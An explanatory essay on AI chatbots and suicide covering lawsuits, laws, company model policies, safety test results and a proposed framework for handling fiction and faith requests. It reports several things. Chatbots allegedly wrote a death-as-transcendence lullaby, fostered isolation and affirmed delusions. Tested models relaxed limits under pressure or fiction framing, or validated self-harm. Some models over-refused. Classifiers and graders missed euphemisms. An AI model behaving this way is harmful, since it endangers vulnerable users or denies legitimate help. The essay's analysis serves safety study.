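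California legislators have proposed further rules to protect children. One bill passed the state senate by 39 votes to 0 and was before an assembly committee in July 2026 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A lawyer told the ABA Journal in 2025 that no federal framework dealt specifically with psychological harm from AI, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices (*Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*).

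Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if nobody intended it. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to tackle content that illegally encourages suicide. As passed, it covers search services and platforms where users share content, so a private chat with a model may fall outside it.

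### The ChatGPT lawsuits

Austin Gordon's case is part of a San Francisco proceeding that grew out of many lawsuits against OpenAI. Seven product liability suits were filed in November 2025 alone, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). Coordination brings cases that raise the same legal questions before one judge, while each family keeps its own claim.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The harms they cite include promoting suicide, assisting it and failing to discourage it. They also allege that the company collected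 children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims at the same time.

The states have an easier task than the families in one respect, because a state can generally win a deception claim without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Such a claim concerns what a company said about its product, so even a complete victory might leave the chatbot's stories unchanged if OpenAI could comply by advertising more modestly.

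### Design, free expression and cause

The families' lawyers argue that the harm comes from design. Adam Raine's parents call their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They point out that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but did not use similar controls to stop conversations about self-harm.

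This argument is strongest when someone could identify the defect without reading the conversation. A system that scores hundreds of messages as dangerous and then does nothing is faulty whatever the messages contain. The argument is weaker when the complaint is about ideas, as when Mathias Habib's family claims that a chatbot was defective because it made Stoic suicides sound admirable. A court that agreed would have to explain why a book containing the same ideas is not defective too. The best answer is probably that the chatbot pressed them on one troubled boy, as Carter pressed Roy.

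Companies also cite what users did in their defence. OpenAI says Raine misused ChatGPT, and James Gatto, a lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, expects results to vary with the user's conduct and the safeguards in place. This defence is stronger against an adult who deliberately disabled a safeguard than against a child who used the product as offered.

Causation may be the families' hardest problem. Kafker called it "an incredibly complex inquiry" in cases of suicide. Although Carter had pressed Roy for weeks, the trial judge found that those messages did not cause his death and based the conviction on what she did in his last moments. Families in civil cases have a lighter burden than prosecutors do, since they need to show only that their account is more likely true than not. But many of them allege months of gradual influence, the kind of cause that the judge rejected in Carter's case.

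### What a rule for chat models can borrow

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a company may have its model decline stories that no American state could ban. People who write model policies can still learn from how judges drew their lines.

The cases give good reason to ask whom a text is for, what its writer knew, and what purpose it serves. A story for publication resembles Osbourne's record, while a story whose hero has the user's name and losses is closer to Carter's messages, whatever the user calls it. Carter knew about Roy's earlier attempts, and users often tell models similar things. Kafker's exception for a dying adult's conversations with family shows that the same gentle words can serve a different purpose.

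Courts require proof of intent, or at least recklessness, because without it people could face prison or heavy damages for merely expressing an unpopular view. The rules for what a model refuses should not require such proof, because no one could prove a model's motives and a declined paragraph harms a user far less than a conviction would. Since a refusal does less harm, a model should also not wait until death is imminent before refusing, even though the incitement test requires imminence.

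The Minnesota court found that a ban on text that "encourages" suicide could reach ordinary discussion. If a company uses the same verb in its policy without giving examples, it is unclear whether its model may write a hymn, a history of Stoicism or a hospice poem.

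## What AI companies' written rules say

OpenAI tells its models not to "encourage or enable" self-harm, using one of the verbs the Minnesota court found too broad. OpenAI and other companies add examples, mostly requests for methods or plain statements of intent. Readers have to infer from more general clauses whether a model may write a farewell in the form of a bedtime story.

The companies publish two kinds of rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how a model should behave, and the companies use them in training. Usage policies set out what customers may do, and the company can warn or suspend anyone who breaks them.

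### OpenAI's rule for adults

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives its self-harm rule Root authority, the highest of five levels, so neither users nor companies that build apps on the model can switch it off. The model must tell the user that they are not alone and that people can help, and advise immediate help if the danger is imminent. It must respond the same way "when context strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the user never mentions suicide. OpenAI's examples include a remark that everyone might be better off if the user went away for good, and an ordinary shopping question that follows news of a lost job.

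This clause could have covered "quieting", the word that Austin Gordon and ChatGPT used for death, but only if the model had recognised the risk. OpenAI doesn't specify how many messages the model should check for that risk. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explains that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process. The system then keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts those are. A model could therefore apply the rule correctly to the parts it receives and still miss what the user confided a week earlier.

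OpenAI published the October text almost three weeks after Gordon's last conversation, so it is a better guide to what the company has asked of later models than to what it asked of the model Gordon used.

Under the same section's rule on delusions, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without affirming or escalating an "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. Jonathan Gavalas's belief that Gemini was a conscious being in captivity would clearly fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a widow's belief that her husband is waiting for her, because many religions teach something similar and the section does not mention religion.

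The April version gives the model a lot of freedom in fiction and philosophy. The model should help with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. Both instructions are sensible, but a conversation can move from one to the other. A pupil who asks what the Stoics thought about suicide should get several views, including the objections. If he asks ChatGPT to play a Stoic mentor, that is a creative request, and he may get only one view. The self-harm rule takes precedence over both instructions, but the model must first detect that it applies.

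OpenAI lets its models edit or translate some material that they would not write themselves, because the user already has it. This exception covers only "restricted" and "sensitive" content, so OpenAI's self-harm rule should still apply to a request to polish a suicide note that the user has already written. None of OpenAI's examples deals with such a request.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists the first version's six rules, none of which mentions suicide or self-harm. Its default behaviours include "Don't try to change anyone's mind". If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and the model was not there to persuade them. The same reply would be dangerous if the user believed that dying is a way home.

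OpenAI asked for feedback on that principle. By April 2025 it listed a nearly identical reply as a violation, although in that example the user had asked the model to change his mind. The April version also gives self-harm instructions as an example of harmful content a user might request.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the later changes. In September 2025 the company replaced its old style of refusal with "safe completion", in which the model helps with whatever part of a request is safe. The October revision extended the self-harm section to delusions and mania. It also added a Root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. This would include the remark ChatGPT allegedly made to Adam Raine, that it had seen everything about him while his brother knew only one side.

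OpenAI's August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter a good deal when the premise is that death leads somewhere better. OpenAI's notice gives no details of that change and mentions no change to the self-harm rule for adults.

### Different rules for teenagers

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT by default should not give anyone instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a fictional story that depicts one. It would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. Brandom (2025), in *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*, quotes the reason: "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens."

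Taken literally, the teenage rule would stop a 16-year-old from writing about a friend's death or about surviving their own crisis. OpenAI's Model Spec principles for users aged 13 to 17, added that December, are less sweeping. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should take "extra care" with self-harm and suicide, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to seek support offline. It should put safety first even when that conflicts with other goals.

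OpenAI is stricter about role-play. In its summary of the December principles, OpenAI says the model should refuse to take part in "self-harm, sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" or in efforts to conceal harm. Fox News reports that the limits for teenagers still apply when the user calls the request fictional, historical or educational. A cautious model might therefore refuse a homework question about Seneca's death, even though the limits don't forbid it.

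These rules work only if OpenAI knows the user's age. The company estimates it and says it will default to the teenage version when unsure. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced that version in August, goes further on relationships. It says the chatbot should avoid romantic language and anything that fosters emotional dependence, and should not suggest that it is conscious or can feel. An adult in Gavalas's position would not get those protections automatically. Mathias Habib, who was 15, died four months after the December principles came out. His chat history could show whether ChatGPT was treating him as a minor.

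### Anthropic's three documents

Anthropic is the only one of these companies whose rule uses the word "glamorize". Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The examples that follow the ban are much narrower than "glamorize" and cover methods, instructions, and ways to hide self-harm from others.

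Anthropic's policy is more specific in neighbouring clauses. On body image, it forbids content that promotes "harmful idealization" of weight or shape, so a text can break the rule through how it portrays bodies, even if it gives no dieting advice. The policy gives no such example for suicide. It also doesn't specify how the suicide ban applies to fiction, whereas the clause on sexual content involving minors explicitly includes fictional settings.

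A usage policy is poorly suited to protecting someone in crisis, because the person who asks for the text is the one who breaks the rule. It is better suited to governing developers, such as one who builds a companion app that presents death as a reunion.

Anthropic's separate protocol on suicide and self-harm is more relevant to stories that present death as transcendence. It aims to prevent content that "promotes or facilitates suicidal ideation", as well as suicide itself. This wording is broader than a ban on encouraging suicide, because a gentle story could promote suicidal thoughts without urging anyone to act. The protocol doesn't explain how to recognise such a story.

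Anthropic's protocol says that when the detection system in Claude's consumer app finds that a user may be having suicidal thoughts, or is working with fiction centred on suicide, the app should display a banner with links to crisis services. A novelist may find the banner irrelevant, but the interruption is small and doesn't block the work or change the story. The protocol describes this detection only for Anthropic's own app, so someone who talks to Claude through another company's product may never see the banner.

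Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on specific bans. Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business customer instructs. A user discussing personal struggles can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs of risk. Explaining what a religious teaching means to believers does not count as endorsing it. That rule helps with a chaplain's request for a reading about heaven, but it doesn't cover a believer's request that Claude apply the teaching to their own death.

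The constitution also leans towards respecting a person's autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only that person. Suicide is not a crime in England or Minnesota, so this principle would be a poor guide by itself, and the provisions about risk to life have to take precedence.

### Google, Character.AI and the comparison

Google's 2025 policy guidelines for the Gemini app rule out text that encourages or enables dangerous activities. One example they list is instructions for suicide. Google says it takes educational, documentary, artistic and scientific purposes into account. The example of suicide instructions would not cover the word "transference" or a promise to wait for someone after death, but the ban on encouragement could, if someone recognised them as encouragement.

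Character.AI's rule is much broader. After Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, the company said its policies did not allow the "promotion or depiction" of self-harm or suicide. A ban on depiction would rule out *13 Reasons Why*, and perhaps some stories about people who survive a crisis, because those usually have to show it first. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them guided interactive stories instead.

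| Rules | Do they name glorifying suicide? | Fiction, role-play, religion and philosophy | The user's state, and over how many turns | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adults | No: "encourage or enable" | Helps with fiction and role-play; gives several views on moral questions; self-harm rule does not mention religion | Indirect signs of risk count; no number of turns | Refuse harmful help, refer to people, stay and talk |
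| OpenAI, under 18 | Not in its public summaries | A fictional, historical or educational label does not lift the limits | Age and signs of risk count; no number of turns | Refuse risky role-play, offer alternatives, involve trusted adults |
| Anthropic | Yes, but the examples are methods, instructions and concealment | Fiction about suicide brings up a helpline banner; explaining a religion is not endorsing it | Signs of distress count; no number of turns | Avoid harmful content, refer to people, stay supportive |
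| Google, Gemini app (2025) | No: instructions are the example | Considers artistic and educational purposes | Not mentioned | Not produce the content |
| Character.AI | Bans "promotion or depiction" | No stated exception for fiction | Age decides access | No open-ended chat for minors |

### Whether the model should end the conversation

OpenAI tells its models that in discussions of mental health they "should never change or quit the conversation". Adam Raine's parents object to this instruction in an amended complaint filed in October 2025. They allege that OpenAI previously instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, the company replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to leave the conversation. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI moved suicide from its list of prohibited content to a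 section on situations that call for extra care.

The parents see these changes as a decision to put engagement ahead of safety. Their argument has some force whatever OpenAI's motives were. ChatGPT had to keep talking to their son about suicide for months without encouraging it, even though its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Ending the chat is a crude measure, but it stops a model whose judgement has drifted from doing more harm in that conversation.

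Crisis work supports continuing the conversation. Anthropic cites evidence-based approaches that treat reducing isolation, helping a person regulate their emotions and making sure they feel heard as critical to stabilising a crisis. Someone who has just told a chatbot what they have told nobody else may feel that it is another rejection if the chatbot ends the conversation, and may not try again with a person. WHO's point that acute risk often passes also favours continuing, since the risk can fall during an hour of calm conversation. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end abusive conversations, it told the model not to do so with users who might hurt themselves, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*.

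That evidence comes mainly from human helpers, who can do things a chatbot usually can't. A counsellor can notice a change of voice, call an ambulance or stay on the line until a relative arrives. The counsellor also works towards ending the conversation once the person is safer and someone else is with them. OpenAI's instruction includes no such end point. Staying with someone for an hour while they decide whom to call is different from staying for three weeks, which may be part of why they don't call anyone.

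Much of the dispute comes from treating the decision to stop writing a story as a decision to stop talking to the person who asked for it. With Gordon, the model could have stopped the lullaby, asked whether he was thinking of suicide, and stayed in the conversation while he contacted someone. OpenAI's wording makes this distinction unnecessarily hard to see, because "never change" the conversation could be read to mean that the model should continue the lullaby. The example in the Model Spec suggests a narrower meaning, that the model breaks the rule if a user mentions suicide and it says it would prefer to talk about something else.

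The levels of authority support that reading. The ban on encouraging self-harm is at Root, while the instruction to stay is at the lower User level, so the ban should take precedence if they conflict. But a developer or user can override a User-level instruction, so a company could build an app on OpenAI's model that ends such conversations.

Neither of OpenAI's two sections on self-harm and mental health tells the model to ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. They say the model should help users "feel heard" and explore what they are experiencing, which ChatGPT arguably did with Gordon. A model that keeps talking with a user but never asks about suicide can be kind for a long time without addressing the danger.

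### The gentle text

OpenAI's sections on self-harm and mental health contain seven worked examples, including a request for methods, an admission of suicidal thoughts and a belief that newscasters can read minds. None of the seven is a story, poem, letter or prayer, and Anthropic's examples include no such texts either. Neither company's examples would cover a story that makes death sound like rest but gives no method and never tells anyone to act.

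These rules would apply differently to Gordon's lullaby. Gordon was an adult and the lullaby was creative writing, which Altman had said ChatGPT should help adults with even when it depicts a suicide. Under OpenAI's rule, the response would depend on whether the model detected a credible risk in the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's ban on glamorising suicide could apply to the text itself, although none of the ban's examples resembles a lullaby. Character.AI's ban might also apply, but only if the model recognised a goodbye to the world as a depiction of suicide.

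Other parts of OpenAI's Model Spec contain the kinds of clause that its self-harm rule lacks. The model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids" violent extremism, whereas the self-harm rule covers aid, and perhaps endorsement, but not praise. OpenAI also says that a recruitment pamphlet remains forbidden even with a disclaimer attached. A hotline number in the middle of a love story about death is much like that disclaimer.

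The Model Spec's rule on political persuasion allows a model to write a persuasive speech for a general audience but not to tailor one to a particular person's characteristics. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments that don't mention his daughters, even though he asked to be persuaded. The Model Spec prohibits personalised political persuasion more explicitly than it prohibits giving a suicidal person a personalised rationale for dying.

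OpenAI could reply, and may well be right, that a clause for every kind of text is unnecessary because a capable model can recognize that a tender farewell encourages suicide when the user is at risk. Broad wording also avoids the problems of filtering for particular images. OpenAI says that the published Model Spec may leave out details and that its models do not yet fully follow it, so a gap in the text might be smaller or larger in practice, and only tests of the models can show which.

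## How models behave when tested

In December 2025 Anthropic published test results for its Claude models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The simplest test used single messages with no prior conversation. Some showed clear risk, such as a request for methods from someone in crisis, and some were benign, such as a question about research on suicide prevention. Others, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress, left the user's intent unclear.

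Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clear-risk messages and refused 0.075% of the benign ones. Anthropic gave no score for the ambiguous messages, which would include most requests for a story about a dying character.

Longer conversations were harder. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The graders checked, among other things, whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing.

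Another test more closely resembles ChatGPT's situation after it had helped Austin Gordon write his lullaby. Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly, and the newer models read those replies as their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had scored almost the same on single messages, so testing only single messages would have missed the difference between them.

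### How many people these conversations involve

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change these numbers because the conversations are rare. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, and nobody corrected for that, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The true share could also be higher, since the figure for users counts only explicit signs and might exclude someone who wrote about "quieting", as Gordon did.

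The company then tested an October 2025 update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 91% of the new version's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the August version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, the model Gordon had used. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% score measures how well the model followed OpenAI's standard, which some clinicians would dispute.

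OpenAI picked these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to everyday use. But even a much lower rate would affect many people. HODL FM, a news site, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million when OpenAI released its estimates. Suppose that each user in the 0.15% has one such conversation a week, and that the model handles 99% of those conversations well:

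800,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.01 = 12,000 failures a week

If models handled 99.9% of cases well, they would still fail 1,200 times a week, or about 62,000 times a year. The failure rates are assumptions, and many failures would be minor, such as a missing helpline number. Even a low rate of needless refusals would also affect many people.

### The models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's September report on how it tested the model, again covers single messages and conversations. For the conversations, Anthropic's policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. A conversation counted as appropriate only if the tested model behaved well throughout.

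| Model | Risky single messages handled safely (API) | Conversations handled appropriately (API) | Conversations handled appropriately (Claude.ai) | Harmless requests refused (API / Claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) | 0% / 0.45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | 0.09% / 0.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | 0.15% / 0.45% |
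| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 100% | 0% / 0.43% |

Other companies use the API to build Claude into their own products. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own app, every conversation begins with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that includes guidance on handling distress. The API tests left this prompt out. Someone who talks to Claude through another company's companion app may therefore get behaviour closer to the lower scores, unless that company has added its own instructions or safeguards.

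Anthropic revises its tests between releases, which may explain part of the gap between Fable 5.1's 60% and the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored in December. *Section 8*, an online summary of an earlier system card, attributes a jump from 64% to 94% between two Claude models to updated graders. Some of the decline may still be real. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. The samples also seem small. About 50 independent conversations would give the 14-point margin of error, so the ranking of the four models on the API means little.

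The reviewers' comments are more informative about gentle text than the scores are. Anthropic found that the new model was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's written rules on self-harm contain no instruction to do this. But the new model also sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, or a user's fears about seeking help. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. Anthropic was right to count them as faults anyway, because a frightened person may remember the one sentence that confirmed the fear.

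Reviewers who tested other harmful subjects found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 when a user gave a legitimate-sounding purpose for a harmful request. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5. The card has no separate rate for fiction about suicide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable was upgraded in November, so the figures in the table are for the previous version.

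OpenAI has concentrated on danger that builds up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully. In its tests, safe responses rose by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the 50% rise could be from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could make a later, harmless request look dangerous.

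OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests, with and without safety signals from earlier conversations, and better results on self-harm for users under 18. These tests suit a story like Gordon's, whose individual sentences could look harmless.

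### Tests from outside the companies

The broadest independent test is *DistressBench* (2026), from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Overall, the 25 models tested scored 68.5% on conversations of several turns and 74.2% on single messages.

Models were better at recognising a crisis than at responding to it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians wanted it to take to connect the person with help. The median model met 46.0% of the criteria for calming the situation, and the best met 74.6%. Gemini's referrals of Jonathan Gavalas to a hotline fit this pattern.

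Independent tests have often been narrow. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, the earlier VERA-MH benchmark used 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns and covered only suicide risk and models from three providers. *K-Bench* notes that people often raise such concerns indirectly. For example, someone who talks about domestic violence may also be suicidal, and a test has to last long enough for that to emerge.

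A test can collect many replies and still cover few questions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with the mental health app Ash, also compared Ash's model with versions of GPT-5. One comparison had 12,000 replies, which came from putting 30 questions to four models 100 times each. The replies show how consistently each model answers those 30 questions, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would answer others.

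### Tests of growing delusions

Anthropic simulates a delusion that grows over time by having one Claude model act as a user across dozens of exchanges, while another model grades the transcript. By this measure, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. OpenAI's October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusion from 27% to 92%.

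The Claude models did much worse when they had to continue older conversations in which Claude may already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The company attributes the results partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and users could find that pushback excessive.

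Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of the conversations about suicide and distress but only 10% of the broader set. The two tests used different conversations and graded different faults, so the gap is hard to interpret. One possible reason for it is that a message about suicide is a clear sign that something is wrong, while a flattering conversation about a special mission may contain no such sign. Gavalas spent weeks in a conversation like this before anyone mentioned dying.

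Simulated users are also more orderly than real ones. Researchers can avoid that problem by studying real logs, as Moore and colleagues did, but they can't use such logs to estimate a failure rate for chatbot users in general.

### What a short test misses

Some of the gap between single messages and long conversations would exist even if models never drifted. If each reply independently had a 98.6% chance of being appropriate, the chance that every reply was appropriate would be 87% for 10 replies and 24% for 100. Real replies are not independent, because a model that has recognized the danger, or has joined in a story about death, may keep responding the same way.

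*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested how safely openly available models responded while a simulated user kept up the pressure. The models responded safely 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but that score did not reliably predict how they behaved later. Existing tests of longer conversations commonly stop after three to ten turns, according to the paper, while Gordon's last thread with ChatGPT ran to 289 pages.

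What a long test covers matters as much as its length. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but the test OpenAI describes used requests for instructions. A model could refuse every one of those requests over hundreds of turns and still help someone write a beautiful farewell.

### Gentle words and automated graders

Companies use other models to grade most of these tests, since clinicians cannot read millions of replies. In one set of OpenAI's tests, a reply passes if a grading model finds nothing in it that company policy disallows. OpenAI reports that the October update raised the score on that set from 87.4% to 93.3% for messages expressing an intent to self-harm. A grading model that has learned to detect methods and explicit encouragement can still pass a lullaby that presents death as transcendence.

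Classifiers that screen live conversations can also underestimate how serious content is. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that this was the usual reason ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked. Euphemisms such as "quieting" make that mistake more likely.

Tests with simulated users may also miss the problem. When one Claude model plays the user and another is under test, the first will probably express distress in ways the second has learned to recognise, and may never use a private word for death.

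Anthropic and OpenAI have published results on suicide and self-harm, but they do not report separate results for spiritual, poetic or afterlife themes. A high overall score therefore does not show whether a model handles a story that presents dying as a way home well or badly.

### Refusing too much

A model that refused every message would get a perfect score on a test made up only of dangerous requests. *DistressBench* criticises existing safety benchmarks for scoring models mainly on refusal, which gives developers a reason to make models overcautious. Anthropic mostly avoids this problem by testing harmless requests too. Its system prompt on Claude.ai greatly improved Fable 5.1's handling of conversations, while refusals of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm rose from zero to 0.45%. The improvement seems worth the extra refusals, at least for the requests in the test. OpenAI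 reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary or judgmental caveats.

Anthropic gives one refusal rate for all harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, with no separate figures for bereaved people or novelists. A widow who asks for a letter in her dead husband's voice is a harder case than a student with a question about prevention research, so a test set made up mostly of questions like the student's would make a model look more permissive than the widow would find it. Counting refusals also misses milder failures, such as when a model writes the letter but interrupts it twice with a helpline number.

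## Sorting requests: fiction, faith, philosophy and the user's own death

A refusal rate means little until someone has decided which requests a model should refuse. The six questions below are one proposed way to decide. They draw on the deaths, the contagion research and the court rulings, and nobody has yet tried them on real conversations.

| Question | Answer that raises concern | A harmless request with the same answer |
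|---|---|---|
| Whose death is the text about? | The user's, or another living person's | A dying woman plans her funeral |
| Does the text recommend dying, or only depict a character who does? | It recommends dying | A student asks for the best case a Stoic could make for suicide |
| Does it draw on the user's own life? | Yes | A survivor writes a memoir |
| Are there signs of present risk anywhere in the conversation? | Yes | Someone who feels hopeless asks for help with a job application |
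| Does the model speak as an authority or a loved one? | Yes | A widow asks for a letter in her husband's voice about their garden |
| Does the text leave out doubt, loss and alternatives? | Yes | A choir asks for a hymn about heaven |

A rule based on any one of these questions would turn away people a model should help and miss people in danger. For example, a ban on stories about the user's own death would allow a novel whose hero has a different name but has suffered all of the user's losses.

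A model should decline to write a text that is about a real person's own death and endorses a reason for that person to bring it about, whether the person is the user or someone who will receive the text. A text endorses a reason when it presents it as a good one for that person. A character in a novel can believe that death is a homecoming, and a memoir can record that its writer once believed it, without the text endorsing that belief.

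Whether the user is already dying also matters. The hope of reunion after death can comfort a woman dying of cancer without giving her a reason to act on it, but it can give a physically healthy widower a reason to end his life.

Suicidal people are often ambivalent, so another reason to die from a source they trust could do serious harm. Declining does much less harm, because novelists, mourners and philosophers can nearly always get what they need without a personalised rationale for dying. *Claude's Constitution* says clear rules make most sense where errors are severe or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Both conditions apply to requests to present the user's own death as transcendence, but other requests call for judgement.

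The remaining questions help a model recognise the combination when nobody has stated it. If a story's hero is given the user's divorce and home town, the hero may now represent the user. An invitation to die in a dead mother's voice endorses dying even without the word "should". The answers can change during a conversation, so the model has to keep checking them.

### Asking first, and knowing what to say next

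When the answers are unclear, the model should ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that discussing suicide with patients often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* recommends patient, warm exploration over a yes-or-no interrogation. The model can ask plainly, then follow with open questions about how often the thoughts come and whether they feel hard to control.

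A model that recognises the danger must also respond well. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the models rarely refused to engage, but Phi-4-mini refused up to 28% of the posts. When the researchers also told the models what a post expressed, refusals fell, but on posts from Reddit four of the eight models gave more replies with at least one fault. GPT-4o-mini's share of faulty replies rose from 39% to 57%. Some models recommended irrelevant support services or an excessive emergency response.

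The researchers then gave the models a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging what the person had said, checking their immediate safety and helping them find support. Faulty replies became significantly less common in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less. With both the protocol and the information about the post, at most 6.6% of replies in any comparison had a fault.

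Goel and colleagues also examined the internal activity of six of the models and altered it in the two that refused most often. In those two, the activity that produces refusals of ordinary harmful requests also contributed to refusals of these posts. Suppressing it made the models engage with the posts, but faults in their replies became more common in five of six comparisons. The study relied on another model to grade all the replies, and it can't show how the protocol would work in a long story because the posts were single disclosures. It does suggest that a company should tell its model what a good reply contains as well as which texts to decline.

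### Fiction and study

A novelist who asks for a cult leader's last sermon needs it to be persuasive, or readers won't believe that anyone stayed. The model should write it, because the preacher and the congregation are invented, but as a scene rather than a speech that would work equally well outside the book. The preacher can address followers by name, a boy can notice who is missing, and a woman who asks a question can find that nobody will sit beside her. Readers will understand the group better from these details than from a long description of paradise, so the preacher's promises can stay short.

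If the novelist then asks for a freestanding version addressed to "you", the model should decline. If one of the followers begins to resemble the novelist, the model should ask about that.

A model can help with an essay on Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* with almost no restrictions, as long as it leaves out the suicide method. A good essay would explain why readers in the 1770s admired Werther's intensity, discuss the suicides that people blamed on the book, and examine what Werther fails to see about his own situation. Arguing that Werther was right is a legitimate thesis, but if the student writes "I am Werther", the model should pause the essay and find out whether they are joking.

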